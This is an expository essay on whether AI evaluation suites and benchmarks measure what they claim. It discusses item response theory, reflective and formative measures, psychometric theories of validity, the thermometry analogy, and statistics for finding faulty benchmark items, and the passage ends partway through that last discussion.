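# Checking whether AI evaluation suites measure what they claim when no model of the phenomenon exists

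## Evaluation suites, and what it means to have no model of the phenomenon

Developers, regulators and researchers judge AI systems largely by testing them. A tester gives a system tasks, such as mathematics problems, coding jobs or requests for dangerous information, then scores each response and reports a number. Each question or task is an *item*. A *benchmark* is a collection of items with a rule for scoring them, and an *evaluation suite* is a set of tasks or benchmarks whose results appear together, often as one overall score. People use these scores to draw conclusions about a broader trait, called the *construct*, such as how well a system reasons or how safe it is. Nobody can observe a construct directly, so every claim about it is an inference from the system's responses.

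*Construct validity* is the strength of that inference, or how far a score supports claims about the construct. It depends on the claim as much as on the questions. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) divides GSM8K, a widely used benchmark of grade-school mathematics word problems, into a phenomenon (multi-step mathematical reasoning), a task (give a short answer to a word problem) and a metric (the answer must match the key exactly). A high score is decent evidence that a system can solve school word problems, as Bean and colleagues accept. It is weaker evidence of logical reasoning in general, because the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic. GSM8K's creators gave their own system a calculator, but other testers may not. A system may also have seen the questions in training, which is called *contamination*. Systems did significantly worse on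 a new set of similar questions, probably for this reason. All these problems weaken the inference from the percentage of correct answers to the construct, even though the percentage itself is accurate.

Kearns (2026) explains in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that users and policymakers want to know whether a system can do mathematics because that determines whether it can file their taxes or teach their children. They care about its performance on any particular mathematics benchmark only as evidence of that ability.

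HELM Safety, a public leaderboard, combines five benchmarks into one normalised mean, which people commonly read as a measurement of safety. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) point out in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* that safety suites add up behaviours that need not rise and fall together, such as refusing harmful requests, avoiding bias and keeping private data private. Two systems with the same total can differ sharply on any one of them. HELM Safety is a *heuristic suite*, meaning one whose items, weights and scoring people chose by judgement, without an explicit account of how the trait produces the answers.

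### What a generative model would add

Any evaluation produces a table with one row per system and one column per item, which the textbook *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025) calls the *response matrix*. The book uses the hypothetical example of 100 language models that answer 1,000 multiple-choice questions and are ranked by accuracy. The ranking scores the models, but it may not measure anything. The height of a mercury column, for example, measures temperature only because we know how mercury expands with heat.

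The counterpart for a test is a *generative model*, which is an explicit probability model of how the construct produces the observed answers. It must be complete enough for a computer to simulate answers from it. The term comes from statistics and is unrelated to generative AI.

The simplest example is the Rasch model, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960 for educational tests. Each system *i* has one number for its ability, $\theta_i$, and each item *j* has one number for its difficulty, $\beta_j$. The chance of a correct answer is

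$$P(Y_{ij}=1)=\sigma(\theta_i-\beta_j), \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

where $\sigma$, the logistic function, turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Only the gap between ability and difficulty matters. If the two are equal, the system has a 50% chance of success. With ability one unit above difficulty the chance is 73%, two units above it is 88%, and one unit below it is 27%. Refinements of the model give each item its own slope, since some questions separate strong systems from weak ones more sharply than others, or a floor for lucky guesses (about 25% on a question with four options). The whole family goes by the name of *item response theory*.

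With such a model, an analyst can simulate data in which the truth is known. Truong and Koyejo supply a short program that draws abilities for 50 imaginary systems and difficulties for 200 imaginary questions, calculates the 10,000 resulting probabilities, and uses them to generate a random response for each cell. The output looks like a real response matrix, except that the programmer knows every system's true ability. Stewart and colleagues used simulation to check whether any items in HarmBench, the set of harmful requests within HELM Safety, favoured one developer's systems over equally able systems from another developer. Because some items will look unfair by chance, they fitted an item response model to the real answers, simulated 5,000 matrices in which the developer made no difference, and used the largest statistics from those matrices to set the threshold for flagging a real item.

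Simulation lets the analyst test *recovery*. The analyst hides the true abilities, runs the estimation procedure on the artificial answers, and checks how close the estimates come. If 50 systems are too few, or if half of them are near-copies of one another, the estimates will be inaccurate, and the analyst learns this before relying on them for real data. Stewart and colleagues, who had 81 systems and 398 items, used a simple pass-or-fail model partly because a richer one with graded scores still needed this kind of validation for such a small pool with so many related systems. They add that this concern also applies to the simple model.

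The analyst can also test *fit*, which can show that the model is wrong. Under the Rasch model, difficulty cancels when one compares two systems, so system A's odds of a correct answer divided by system B's equal $e^{\theta_A-\theta_B}$ on every item. If A has three times B's odds on one question, it must have three times B's odds on all of them. If A reliably beats B at algebra and B reliably beats A at geometry, then one ability number per system cannot be right, and more data will not fix this. The model also constrains the statistics of single items, which analysts use to find faulty questions. When the Rasch model does hold, the count of correct answers carries all the information about ability that the answers contain, so a plain percentage is a defensible summary. Under most other models, the percentage loses some of that information.

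None of these three checks is possible with a heuristic suite. Nobody can simulate what the answers to HELM Safety would look like if the mean tracked safety, because nobody has specified how safety produces answers. There is nothing to recover, because the score is defined as the mean of five benchmark scores and so cannot come out wrong. And without a prediction about the response matrix, no pattern in it counts as misfit. An analyst can still simulate pure noise by flipping coins weighted to match each item's pass rate, as Stewart and colleagues also do. This baseline is useful for ruling out the possibility that the responses have no structure at all, but the analyst cannot simulate the more informative baseline, a suite that works as intended.

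Anyone can fit a Rasch model to an existing response matrix, and some indices are built on this kind of model from the start. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers represent AI capabilities, describes the Epoch Capabilities Index, for which the research group Epoch AI uses item response theory to estimate benchmark difficulty and system ability together. On its scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Because an index of this kind has a generative model, its makers can simulate data from it, check whether they recover the parameters they put in, and test how well the model fits the real responses.

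A fitted model describes answers in terms of some quantity without identifying what it is. Kearns finds that the capabilities standard factor models extract from benchmark results are often proxies for the size of the systems. Also, if a Rasch model fits a heuristic suite badly, the suite's builders can dismiss the result, because they never committed to the model. The analyst has tested only their own hypothesis about the suite. That is well worth doing, but it doesn't supply the missing account of reasoning or safety.

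### Reflective and formative measures

Part of what is missing is an account of whether a concept causes the things one observes or is defined by them. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper on evaluating generative AI as social science measurement, hold that a proper definition must explain this.

In a *reflective* measure, the trait causes the item scores. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper against giving AI systems tests designed for humans, write this as

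$$x_i=\nu_i+\lambda_i\xi+\varepsilon_i$$

The score $x_i$ on item *i* is a baseline $\nu_i$, plus the trait $\xi$ multiplied by a loading $\lambda_i$ (how strongly this item responds to the trait), plus error. The equation comes from classical test theory, in which an observed score is a true score plus random error, as *A critical review of scoring options for clinical measurement tools* (2015) explains. The Rasch model is also reflective, because raising a system's ability improves its chances on every item.

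In a *formative* measure, the items together define the trait:

$$\eta=\tau+\sum_i\gamma_i y_i+\delta$$

Here the trait $\eta$ is a constant plus a weighted sum of the items $y_i$, with weights $\gamma_i$ and a remainder $\delta$ for whatever the items leave out. *The COSMIN checklist for evaluating the methodological quality of studies* (2010), a guide to health measurement, gives the example of a stress questionnaire that asks about job loss, a death in the family and divorce. These events cause stress rather than result from it, and there is no reason to expect someone who has lost a job to be getting divorced as well.

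A rough way to tell the two apart is to ask whether removing an item would change what the construct means, as Muñoz (2025) recommends in *A formative measurement validation methodology for survey questionnaires*. Replacing one GSM8K problem with another of the same sort still leaves a test of school mathematics, whereas removing the privacy tests from a safety suite narrows what "safety" means.

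This matters because most standard checks come from the reflective tradition. The best known is *internal consistency*, usually measured by Cronbach's alpha, a statistic that rises towards 1 as the items correlate more strongly. A low alpha suggests a problem with a reflective measure, because items with a common cause should correlate, but it is not evidence for or against a formative measure. The expert panel behind the COSMIN checklist agreed that alpha can be interpreted only when the items form a reflective model and measure a single construct.

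Acting on alpha anyway can make a suite worse. Suppose a safety suite has three refusal tests that correlate at 0.7 with one another, plus a bias test and a privacy test that correlate with none of the other tests. On standardised scores alpha is 0.57, which many researchers would call poor. Dropping the bias and privacy tests raises it to 0.88. By the usual rule the suite has improved, although it now covers only refusal. The same mistake can also make redundant tests look good. High correlations are reassuring in a reflective measure, but Muñoz treats them in a formative one as a sign of redundancy, which also makes any estimated weights unstable.

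The useful questions about a formative measure are therefore whether it covers all the ingredients, how it weights them, and how the total relates to things outside it. The weights need a defence because they are part of the definition, but in practice they often depend on how many questions someone happened to collect. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge across 57 subjects, has 303 questions in chemistry and 1,763 in law, by the count of Sühr and colleagues, so a plain average over questions gives law nearly six times the weight of chemistry. Sühr and colleagues see no reason why law should be the better indicator of general intelligence, and they find it absurd to suppose that extra training on legal questions would make a system more intelligent, though it would raise the average. The MMLU score is merely unbalanced if it is read as a weighted sum of school subjects, but it has a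 deeper problem if it is read as the effect of a single underlying trait, because a developer can change the score without changing the trait.

Builders seldom specify which kind of measure a suite is, and the data may not settle the question. *A widely used corporate digital-transformation index is not fully measurement-invariant* (2026), an audit of an index that rates companies' digital transformation by counting words, acknowledges the same difficulty with that index. Its approach seems sensible for AI suites. The audit leaves open what the index is, and fits reflective models to test what users *assume* when they compare firms on it as though it were one quantity. It also cautions, and this applies equally to AI, that a finding about the trait in the fitted model does not automatically carry over to the plain composite score that people publish.

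Some researchers would reject the formative option altogether. Edwards (2011), in *The Fallacy of Formative Measurement*, an article on management research, argues that enthusiasm for it rests on ideas about constructs, measures and causality that are "difficult to defend". The objection has some force for AI suites. If safety is defined as the average of five benchmarks, the score cannot be wrong about safety, and claiming to have measured something becomes hard to distinguish from deciding what to add up. Truong and Koyejo discuss another possibility, that items form a network of skills which reinforce one another directly, with no common cause. On that view too, the total is only a summary. People on either side could accept reporting the components separately, which Bean and colleagues recommend wherever a phenomenon has parts. Stewart and colleagues want evidence that a score can be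 read as a single attribute before anyone uses it to compare systems.

### How benchmark builders proceed in practice

Bean and colleagues also provide the best evidence on how often builders supply any of this. They started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search for benchmarks of language models left 2,189. GPT-4o mini, a small language model, narrowed these to 522, and 29 expert reviewers kept the 445 that introduced a new or substantially modified benchmark. One main reviewer then coded each paper's phenomenon, task, metric and claims.

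Of the papers, 78.2% define what they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions are contested, such as that of "harmlessness". Only about 41% of the benchmarks therefore rest on a definition that is both stated and widely agreed. The phenomenon is a composite of several sub-abilities in 61.2% of cases and a single whole in 36.5%, so for most benchmarks the question of what the total score means arises even before anyone combines them into a suite. Items are often chosen for convenience, with 12.3% of the benchmarks taking all their items from readily available data and another 27.0% taking some.

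Of the articles, 53.4% offer some evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. The first figure is generous because it includes papers whose evidence is an argument from design, for instance that the tasks come from real coding work. Fewer papers made comparisons that could have revealed problems with the benchmark. Of all the articles, 35.2% compared their results with those of other benchmarks for similar phenomena, and 31.2% compared them with a more realistic setting.

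These percentages are less precise than their decimals suggest. Two reviewers independently coded a random sample of 46 papers, and their agreement averaged .524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a yes-or-no question, that corresponds to agreeing about 76% of the time. The 16.0% is probably more reliable than the 47.8% or the 61.2%, because whether a paper reports a statistical test is close to a plain fact, while deciding whether a definition is contested or a phenomenon is composite takes much the same kind of judgement that went into the benchmarks. The review also excludes benchmarks that industry laboratories release without peer review, and it covers nothing after 2024. Still, only enormous coding errors could turn 16% into a majority, so the broad finding that benchmark builders rely mostly on judgement and rarely on statistical tests looks safe.

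Wallach and colleagues note that abstract concepts have no directly observable, universally agreed scores to check a measurement against. Evaluators therefore have to rely on indirect evidence. They can examine the argument that a score measures the construct, look for odd patterns in the answers, and see which tasks' scores rise and fall together. They can also re-score the suite under different weights, or alter prompts and plant faults to see whether the score responds as it should. Outside the suite, they can compare its scores with human judgements and results in use, and track how the scores change over time.

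## Arguments about whether a measure can be validated without a theory

None of these checks compares a score with the construct itself, and psychologists have argued since the 1950s about how much such indirect evidence can show. Some hold that validating a test requires a theory of the trait, however sketchy. Others hold that the trait must exist and cause the scores. Still others require only a good argument for the conclusions people draw from the scores. The dispute matters for heuristic suites because their builders have tasks and scores but usually very little theory.

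### A network of laws

An employer who uses a block-stacking test to pick factory workers can validate it just by correlating the scores with job performance. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) asked how to validate a test when no outcome is good enough to serve as the standard, as with a test of anxiety.

In their example, scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The test can be used to predict sweating without any interpretation of what it measures. But if someone claims that it measures proneness to anxiety, a critic can reply that it measures academic ambition. If the critic is right, a financial threat should produce different results. Further studies can help decide between the two explanations. Suppose they show that the scores also correlate at 0.45 with friends' ratings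 of tenseness and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. Ambition then looks like a poor explanation, and the results support the anxiety claim if the theory of anxiety predicts this pattern.

Cronbach and Meehl call the underlying set of laws a *nomological network*. The laws link observables to one another, constructs to observables, and constructs to one another, and at least some of them must involve observables. A construct gets its meaning from its place in the network. On this view, validation without any theory is impossible because there would be no predictions to confirm.

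However, the theory can be very thin. At the extreme, a construct is only a summary of tasks that correlate, plus a guess that untried tasks of the same kind will correlate with them. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a psychologist who assembles seven subtests of intelligence from background notions of "intellect". Vocabulary, arithmetic, general information and spotting similarities correlate, while reaction time and two other subtests do not. The psychologist concludes that the common element is the manipulation of words. Then a block puzzle with instructions in mime correlates closely with the same four subtests, which casts doubt on the verbal interpretation. The psychologist has no theory of how minds work, but the interpretation still implied a prediction that could fail.

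The builders of a heuristic suite could test an explanation of their results in the same way. If scores on five safety benchmarks rise and fall together, and the builders attribute this to a general unwillingness to cause harm, then scores on a new test of that disposition, perhaps in another language, should move with the other five. If the builders never say what the benchmarks have in common, they make no such prediction that could turn out to be wrong.

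Even a partial theory can sometimes put numerical bounds on a test's validity. Suppose creativity is defined as independent of knowledge, and a supposed creativity test correlates at 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. The square of a correlation is the proportion of variation that two measures share, so at least 16% of the test's reliable variation has nothing to do with creativity. If the test also correlates at 0.60 with a laboratory puzzle that does draw on creativity, the share due to creativity is tentatively at least 36%, and so lies between 36% and 84%. This range is wide, and the lower bound fails if the puzzle and the test overlap for some irrelevant reason. But the calculation requires only a claim about what creativity is not, which is far less than a generative model.

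Failed predictions are harder to interpret because the result alone does not show whether the test fails to measure the construct, the network is wrong, or the study was poor. Cronbach and Meehl allow investigators to repair the theory only if they then test the new version on fresh data. Until then, people should not rely on the test. This rule seems right for AI suites too, because it is easy to redefine "safety" after an awkward result.

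Researchers must also share the network. If one researcher means open assault by "aggressiveness" and another includes repressed hostility, evidence that convinces one of them may count against the test for the other. AI evaluators often face this problem, since nearly half of the definitions that Bean and colleagues found in benchmark papers were contested. Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers in psychology have carried out the programme, and that the construct validity of many popular measures is therefore unknown.

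### Causes

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, propose a much simpler definition of validity. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. They want researchers to study the processes by which the attribute affects the scores, rather than how it relates to other attributes.

Correlations might not be enough to validate a measure. For example, an AI system's release date correlates with its reasoning ability, since newer systems usually reason better, and with most of the things that reasoning ability predicts. But release date does not measure reasoning, because improving a system's reasoning would not change its release date.

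To show that HELM Safety's mean score is valid in this sense, someone would have to show that AI systems have an attribute of safety, and that having more of it causes them to refuse harmful requests, avoid bias and protect private data. Until then, nobody has grounds for thinking that there is an attribute for the score to measure. The score might still be valid, since on this view validity is a fact about the world and does not depend on what anyone has shown. A formative measure cannot be valid in this sense, because a trait that consists of the item scores cannot also cause them.

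Borsboom and different co-authors later attacked the idea that validity belongs to interpretations and reflects the strength of the evidence for them. *The end of construct validity* (2009) points out that, on this view, measurements of phlogiston, which chemists once thought burning released, would have been valid until chemists refuted the theory. The interpretation that a test measures nothing could also be highly valid.

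The phlogiston case is less damaging than it looks, because people can have good evidence for something false. Cronbach and Meehl write that a construct is "at best adopted, never demonstrated to be 'correct.'" Much of the disagreement disappears if we use "valid" for what is true and "validated" for what the evidence supports. The remaining disagreement is about which evidence to look for. On the causal view, even a large table of correlations counts for little until someone explains what produces them. Cronbach and Meehl also accepted evidence about what produces the scores. They cite a study of a Navy aptitude test that observed how people solved the problems and found that the test drew on both spatial visualisation and mathematical reasoning.

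A more serious difficulty is that the causal view gives little help at the start of an inquiry, when researchers often need measurements before they can find out whether an attribute exists and how it works.

### Arguments for a particular use

A third tradition in psychology does not require any particular kind of evidence or theory. *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) defines validity as an overall judgement of how well evidence and reasoning support the interpretation of a score and the actions people base on it. If a study of real-world outcomes is impractical, other evidence can make up for its absence, as long as the whole argument remains compelling.

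Messick identifies two threats that such an argument must address. A test may leave out important parts of the construct, or its scores may reflect things that are irrelevant to it. Irrelevant difficulty lowers scores, as when a history test is full of hard prose, and irrelevant easiness raises them, as when pupils already know the passage in a reading test. In AI evaluations, a strict answer format can likewise make a system fail a problem it can solve, and contamination can let it pass one it cannot solve.

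Deciding what is irrelevant to a measure still requires theory. Messick's example is skill in communicating mathematical ideas, which is arguably irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge but part of the construct in a test of the broader "mathematical power" that American teachers wanted to assess. Similarly, if a safety suite marks systems down for refusing harmless requests, whether the penalty makes the score more or less valid depends on whether safety includes being useful.

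Michael Kane, an American specialist in educational testing, gave this approach its most practical form. The evaluator lists the inferences that lead from the answers to the decision and checks each one. Suppose a hospital wants to use a benchmark of medical questions to choose an AI assistant. It has to infer that the answer key is right, that the system would do as well on similar questions, that answering such questions reflects how well it would help doctors, and that the hospital should buy the system with the best score. Sampling more questions strengthens the second inference but not the third.

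The more a validity argument concludes, the more theory it needs. Builders of heuristic suites can therefore defend modest claims now and leave larger ones until they know more. But they can also shrink a claim until it is trivially true. For example, the claim that HELM Safety's score is the mean of five benchmark scores needs no defence, but people don't consult the leaderboard to learn that. A fluent argument also cannot replace a risky prediction. Cronbach and Meehl warned against tests that came with "a finespun network of rationalizations" instead of validation.

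### How people came to trust thermometers

Thermometry is the best-known case of people validating a measure before they had a theory of what it measured. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher of science Hasok Chang reconstructs how they determined mercury's expansion with heat before they had thermometers they could trust.

Chang describes the problem using temperature. We cannot observe the quantity we want to measure, *X* (temperature), directly, so we infer it from something we can observe, *Y* (the length of the column in a thermometer). This inference needs a law, $X=f(Y)$. To test the law, we would need to know *X* on a range of occasions, but we were relying on the thermometer to measure *X*.

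Some early attempts to avoid this circularity reintroduced it in another assumption. In the eighteenth century Jean-André De Luc, a natural philosopher from Geneva, mixed hot and cold water in known proportions and compared the thermometer's reading with the calculated temperature. Equal amounts of water at 0° and 100° should give 50°, and mercury thermometers came closer to the calculated values than thermometers using other liquids. But the calculation assumes that warming water by one degree takes the same amount of heat anywhere on the scale, and checking that assumption requires a thermometer.

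In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault tried to test thermometers with almost no assumptions. He relied on the idea that a body has only one temperature at a time, so if a type of thermometer gives true temperatures, all thermometers of that type must give the same reading in the same situation. He therefore compared thermometers of the same type, varying the details of their construction. Mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass agreed at the freezing and boiling points of water, where their makers had set the scale, but differed by several degrees at high temperatures. Air thermometers agreed closely even when he filled them with air at different densities. Regnault adopted the air thermometer for his own work.

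Checking whether instruments of the same type agree can rule out an inadequate measure. Regnault showed, without needing a theory of heat, that mercury thermometers made with different glass can disagree. Two thermometers that disagree cannot both be right, so "the reading of a mercury thermometer" is not a satisfactory definition of temperature unless it also specifies the glass.

Agreement among the air thermometers established much less, because if air expands unevenly as it warms, they will all be wrong together. Their agreement is also compatible with infinitely many scales. Suppose everyone replaced each reading *r* with $r^2/100$. Freezing water would still read 0 and boiling water 100, hotter things would still read higher, and thermometers that agreed before would still agree. But water that used to read 50° would now read 25°. Regnault's thermometers would have agreed equally well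 on either scale, so his comparisons could not show which scale was right or what temperature is.

Thermometers improved through a series of corrections, each starting from an imperfect standard. People first judged heat by touch. Instruments without numbers agreed with touch well enough that people gave them some trust and then used them to correct touch, for instance to explain why lukewarm water feels warm to a cold hand. People also used these instruments to show that freezing and boiling points were steady enough to anchor a numerical scale. Around 1850 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, used the theory of heat engines to define temperature without reference to any particular substance, and he and James Joule measured how real gases depart from the ideal. Their measurements, made with ordinary thermometers, provided small corrections to the air thermometer. Chang calls this process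 *epistemic iteration*.

Cronbach and Meehl had told a shorter version of the thermometer story as a model for psychology, and compared it to intelligence testing. Psychologists first accepted the Binet scale because it agreed with teachers' judgements of their pupils, but by the 1950s they trusted the score over the teachers. The parallel is only partial, because the thermometer also made other regularities sharper, such as the melting points of pure materials, and eventually acquired a detailed physical explanation. Psychologists' preference for the test over the teachers does not by itself show that they were right.

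Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, use the example of the thermometer to argue that AI evaluators should refine their concepts and their tests together. In one scenario they imagine, developers who find after release that users often misunderstand the working code a system writes could add legibility to what they test for. This plan is sensible but will be harder to carry out than it was for temperature, because AI evaluators have few phenomena as stable as the boiling point of water at a fixed pressure.

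### What it takes to get from AI scores to claims

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, apply the argument-based approach to AI benchmarks. They write an inference as

$$M(F)\wedge A\rightarrow I$$

where $M(F)$ is the measured performance of a set of models, $A$ is a set of additional assumptions and $I$ is the conclusion. The evaluator states $I$, works out which assumptions would make it follow, collects evidence for and against them, and narrows $I$ to whatever the evidence can support.

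The least demanding conclusion is that a system would do about as well on new questions from the same source. This can be justified statistically, without a theory of the trait, if the test questions are numerous, independent of the system, and randomly sampled from a single population. But a heuristic suite is rarely a random sample of any population, so its builders may not be entitled to even this conclusion about their questions as a whole.

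Broader conclusions from a benchmark score require more assumptions. ImageNet, a benchmark in which systems sort photographs into 1,000 categories, was for years the main measure of progress in computer vision, and the best error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015. Treating these figures as error rates for image classification in general assumes that the categories, labels and scoring rule represent that task. Freiesleben and Zezulka give several reasons to doubt this. Of the 1,000 categories, 120 are dog breeds. About a fifth of the images could reasonably carry more than one label, but each has only one. A system also gets five guesses per image, so it scores full marks on a picture of a miniature schnauzer if one guess is correct and the other four are "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan".

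Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a second ImageNet by following the original procedure, then ran existing models on it. The models did about 11–14% worse, but their order stayed the same. This experiment is very like Regnault's test, although Freiesleben and Zezulka do not describe it that way. Two instruments of the same design gave different numbers, as mercury thermometers made with different glass did, so neither number can be *the* error rate for image classification. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore drop the claim about error rates but keep the claim that models which rank higher on ImageNet are generally better at classifying images.

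The other cases concern conclusions that go beyond the task. GraphCast, an AI weather model, beat the leading conventional forecasting system on several measures in WeatherBench, a benchmark backed by a mature physical science. Energy companies still could not choose a model from the rankings alone, because they need to know how uncertain a forecast is, which GraphCast does not provide. Having a good theory of the phenomenon is therefore not enough to establish whether a score suits a particular use.

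In the Fragile Families Challenge, 160 teams used survey data on some 4,200 families to predict how the lives of American teenagers had turned out. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best score for any outcome was 0.23. Concluding from these scores that lives are unpredictable assumes that the survey recorded everything relevant. Later interviews with 40 of the children and their families revealed influences the survey had missed, such as one girl's strong support network outside her immediate family. Anyone who infers from low scores that AI systems lack some ability makes a similar assumption about the test.

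In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) first ask whether a claim concerns a *criterion*, which can be observed directly, or a *construct*, which cannot. Their main example is GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The claim that a system can answer questions of this sort requires evidence that GPQA covers the subjects properly and that performance holds up in other settings. The claim that the system's GPQA score predicts results on doctoral qualifying exams requires data on those exams. Neither claim requires a theory of scientific reasoning. If the score predicts the exam results reliably, people can use it for that purpose while they still disagree about what it measures.

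The claim that a system has general reasoning ability needs different evidence, namely that GPQA scores correlate with other measures of reasoning and not with memorised facts. Salaudeen and colleagues think that interpreting this evidence takes a nomological network, which AI research does not yet have. They give one for human intelligence as an illustration but warn that it may not apply to machines. This gap matters in practice because the EU's AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators of whether a model poses systemic risk, which is much closer to a construct than to an exam result.

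For heuristic suites, I think this division of labour is the most useful answer to the question of theory.

### Rankings without a construct

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt gives a reason to worry less about constructs. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". They drove decades of progress even though they grew out of intuition and researchers put test sets online that statisticians would have kept private. His explanation is that model rankings carry over from one dataset to another even though scores do not. Striking evidence comes from ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images designed to differ from ImageNet in every respect except size. When researchers trained the main model designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

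Checking whether systems rank in the same order across datasets largely avoids the need for a construct when the aim is to choose between designs. The prediction that whatever wins on one image dataset will probably win on the next is a claim about a criterion, and it has a good record. Researchers can test it without defining the ability to classify images, but they still have to decide which datasets ought to agree, which requires at least the thin kind of theory that Cronbach and Meehl describe. A stable order also doesn't show what the better systems have more of, which could be something as general as size.

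It is also unclear how far the finding extends to language models. The ImageNot experiments trained every design on the same data, so they compared methods of learning. A language-model leaderboard compares finished products, whose makers may have prepared them for the test to very different degrees. Hardt makes this point himself and suggests giving every model the same task-specific training before testing it. He adds that the stability of rankings does not extend to those that combine many tasks, which most suites produce. By October 2026, he considered benchmarks fundamentally broken but repairable, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026).

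Even a perfectly stable ranking would not be enough for many safety decisions. Suppose two systems give harmful answers to 1% and 2% of the requests in one suite, and to 10% and 20% of those in another. The first system ranks as safer on both suites, but a regulator who tolerates harmful answers to at most 5% of requests would approve both systems based on the first suite and reject both based on the second.

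## Evidence from answer patterns: finding faulty questions

The simplest statistical check on a suite is to look for items on which weak systems do better than strong ones. This requires only a response matrix showing which systems got each item right, which anyone who has run the suite already has. School examiners have long done the same with test questions. When the best pupils miss a question that the worst pupils answer correctly, someone should reread the question and its answer key. The check needs no theory of reasoning or safety. It assumes only that systems that do better on some of the items in an average should tend to do better on the others.

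*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) applied this kind of check to nine benchmarks. On the benchmark where it worked best, reviewers confirmed faults in 42 of the 50 most suspicious questions. The strength of this evidence depends on the assumptions behind the statistics.

### Measuring whether items agree

Suppose six systems, listed from strongest to weakest, answer four items. A 1 marks a correct answer.

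| System | A | B | C | D | A + B + C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The *item-total correlation* measures how systems' results on one item correlate with their total scores. The two systems that got D right scored 1 and 0 on the other three items, while the four that got it wrong scored 3, 3, 2 and 2. The correlation between D and the score on the other three items is about -0.88. If D stays in the total, it is -0.69, because the item then correlates partly with itself. Truong and colleagues keep the item in the total, which makes little difference when a benchmark has hundreds of items.

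A low correlation suggests a faulty item only if the total is a fair guide to the trait, so most of the other items must be sound and measure the same trait. One odd item can also distort the correlations of the others. B is a good question, yet its correlation with the sum of A, C and D is exactly 0. Without D, it rises to 0.69. An analyst should therefore recalculate after each correction instead of discarding every item with a low correlation at once.

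A difference in difficulty between two items also limits how high their ordinary correlation can be. In the table, every system that got the harder item C right also got the easier item A right, so the two items never rank a pair of systems in opposite orders. Their correlation is still only 0.32, the highest possible when five systems pass one item and two pass the other.

The *scalability coefficient* corrects for this. The American psychologist Jane Loevinger proposed it, and the Dutch political scientist Rob Mokken built a method of test construction around it. It divides the covariance of two items, a measure of how far their results move together, by the largest covariance that their pass rates allow:

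$$H_{jk}=\frac{p_{jk}-p_jp_k}{\min\{p_j(1-p_k),\;p_k(1-p_j)\}}$$

Here $p_j$ is the share of systems that pass item *j*, and $p_{jk}$ is the share that pass both *j* and *k*. For A and C the coefficient is 1, as it should be. For D it is -2 with A, -2 with B and -0.5 with C, an average of -1.5. Truong and colleagues use a related score, which divides the sum of an item's covariances with the other items by the variation that chance would produce.

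Mokken's method assumes that the items reflect a single trait and that more of the trait never lowers the chance of success. It also assumes *local independence*, meaning that among systems of equal ability, success on one item does not predict success on another. Unlike the Rasch model, it does not assume a particular curve linking ability to success. But its usual cut-off values are arbitrary, and the coefficient depends on the difficulty of the other items.

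The *tetrachoric correlation* handles difficulty differently, by treating each pass or fail as the visible result of a hidden continuous quantity, much as a pass mark turns an exam score into a yes or no. It is the correlation between the two items' hidden quantities that would reproduce the number of systems passing both items, only one, or neither. If 100 systems take two items, 50 pass each item, and 40 pass both, the ordinary correlation is 0.60 and the tetrachoric correlation is 0.81.

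This calculation assumes that the hidden quantities jointly follow a normal distribution, which researchers rarely check. It is also unstable when one of the four possible combinations of results never occurs. Every pair of items in the six-system table lacks at least one combination, so every estimate goes to +1 or -1. Truong and colleagues score each item by averaging its tetrachoric correlations with all the others. A high average doesn't prove that the items share one trait, and selecting items with high averages can narrow a test to near-duplicates.

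Cronbach's alpha describes the whole set of items:

$$\alpha=\frac{k}{k-1}\left(1-\frac{\sum_j s_j^2}{s_T^2}\right)$$

where *k* is the number of items, $s_j^2$ is the variance of item *j*, and $s_T^2$ is the variance of the total scores. An analyst can use it to find faulty items by removing each in turn and seeing whether alpha rises. In the example alpha is -0.94 with D and 0.73 without it.

Alpha equals the reliability of the total only if all the items depend equally strongly on one trait and their errors are independent. If some items depend on the trait more strongly than others, alpha is too low. Alpha also rises with the number of items. A test of 1,000 items with an average correlation of 0.05 has an alpha of about 0.98, so a high value is unremarkable for a large AI benchmark, and removing one bad item will hardly change it. Truong and Koyejo give the extreme case of a benchmark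 made of 1,000 copies of one easy question, which would be extremely consistent but nearly useless.

### Two explanations for the same number

D might have a wrong answer key. If it is a yes-or-no question and the key has the answers swapped, the four strongest systems answered correctly but were marked wrong. Correcting the key changes D's results to 111100, identical to B's, and changes its correlation with the other three items from -0.88 to +0.88.

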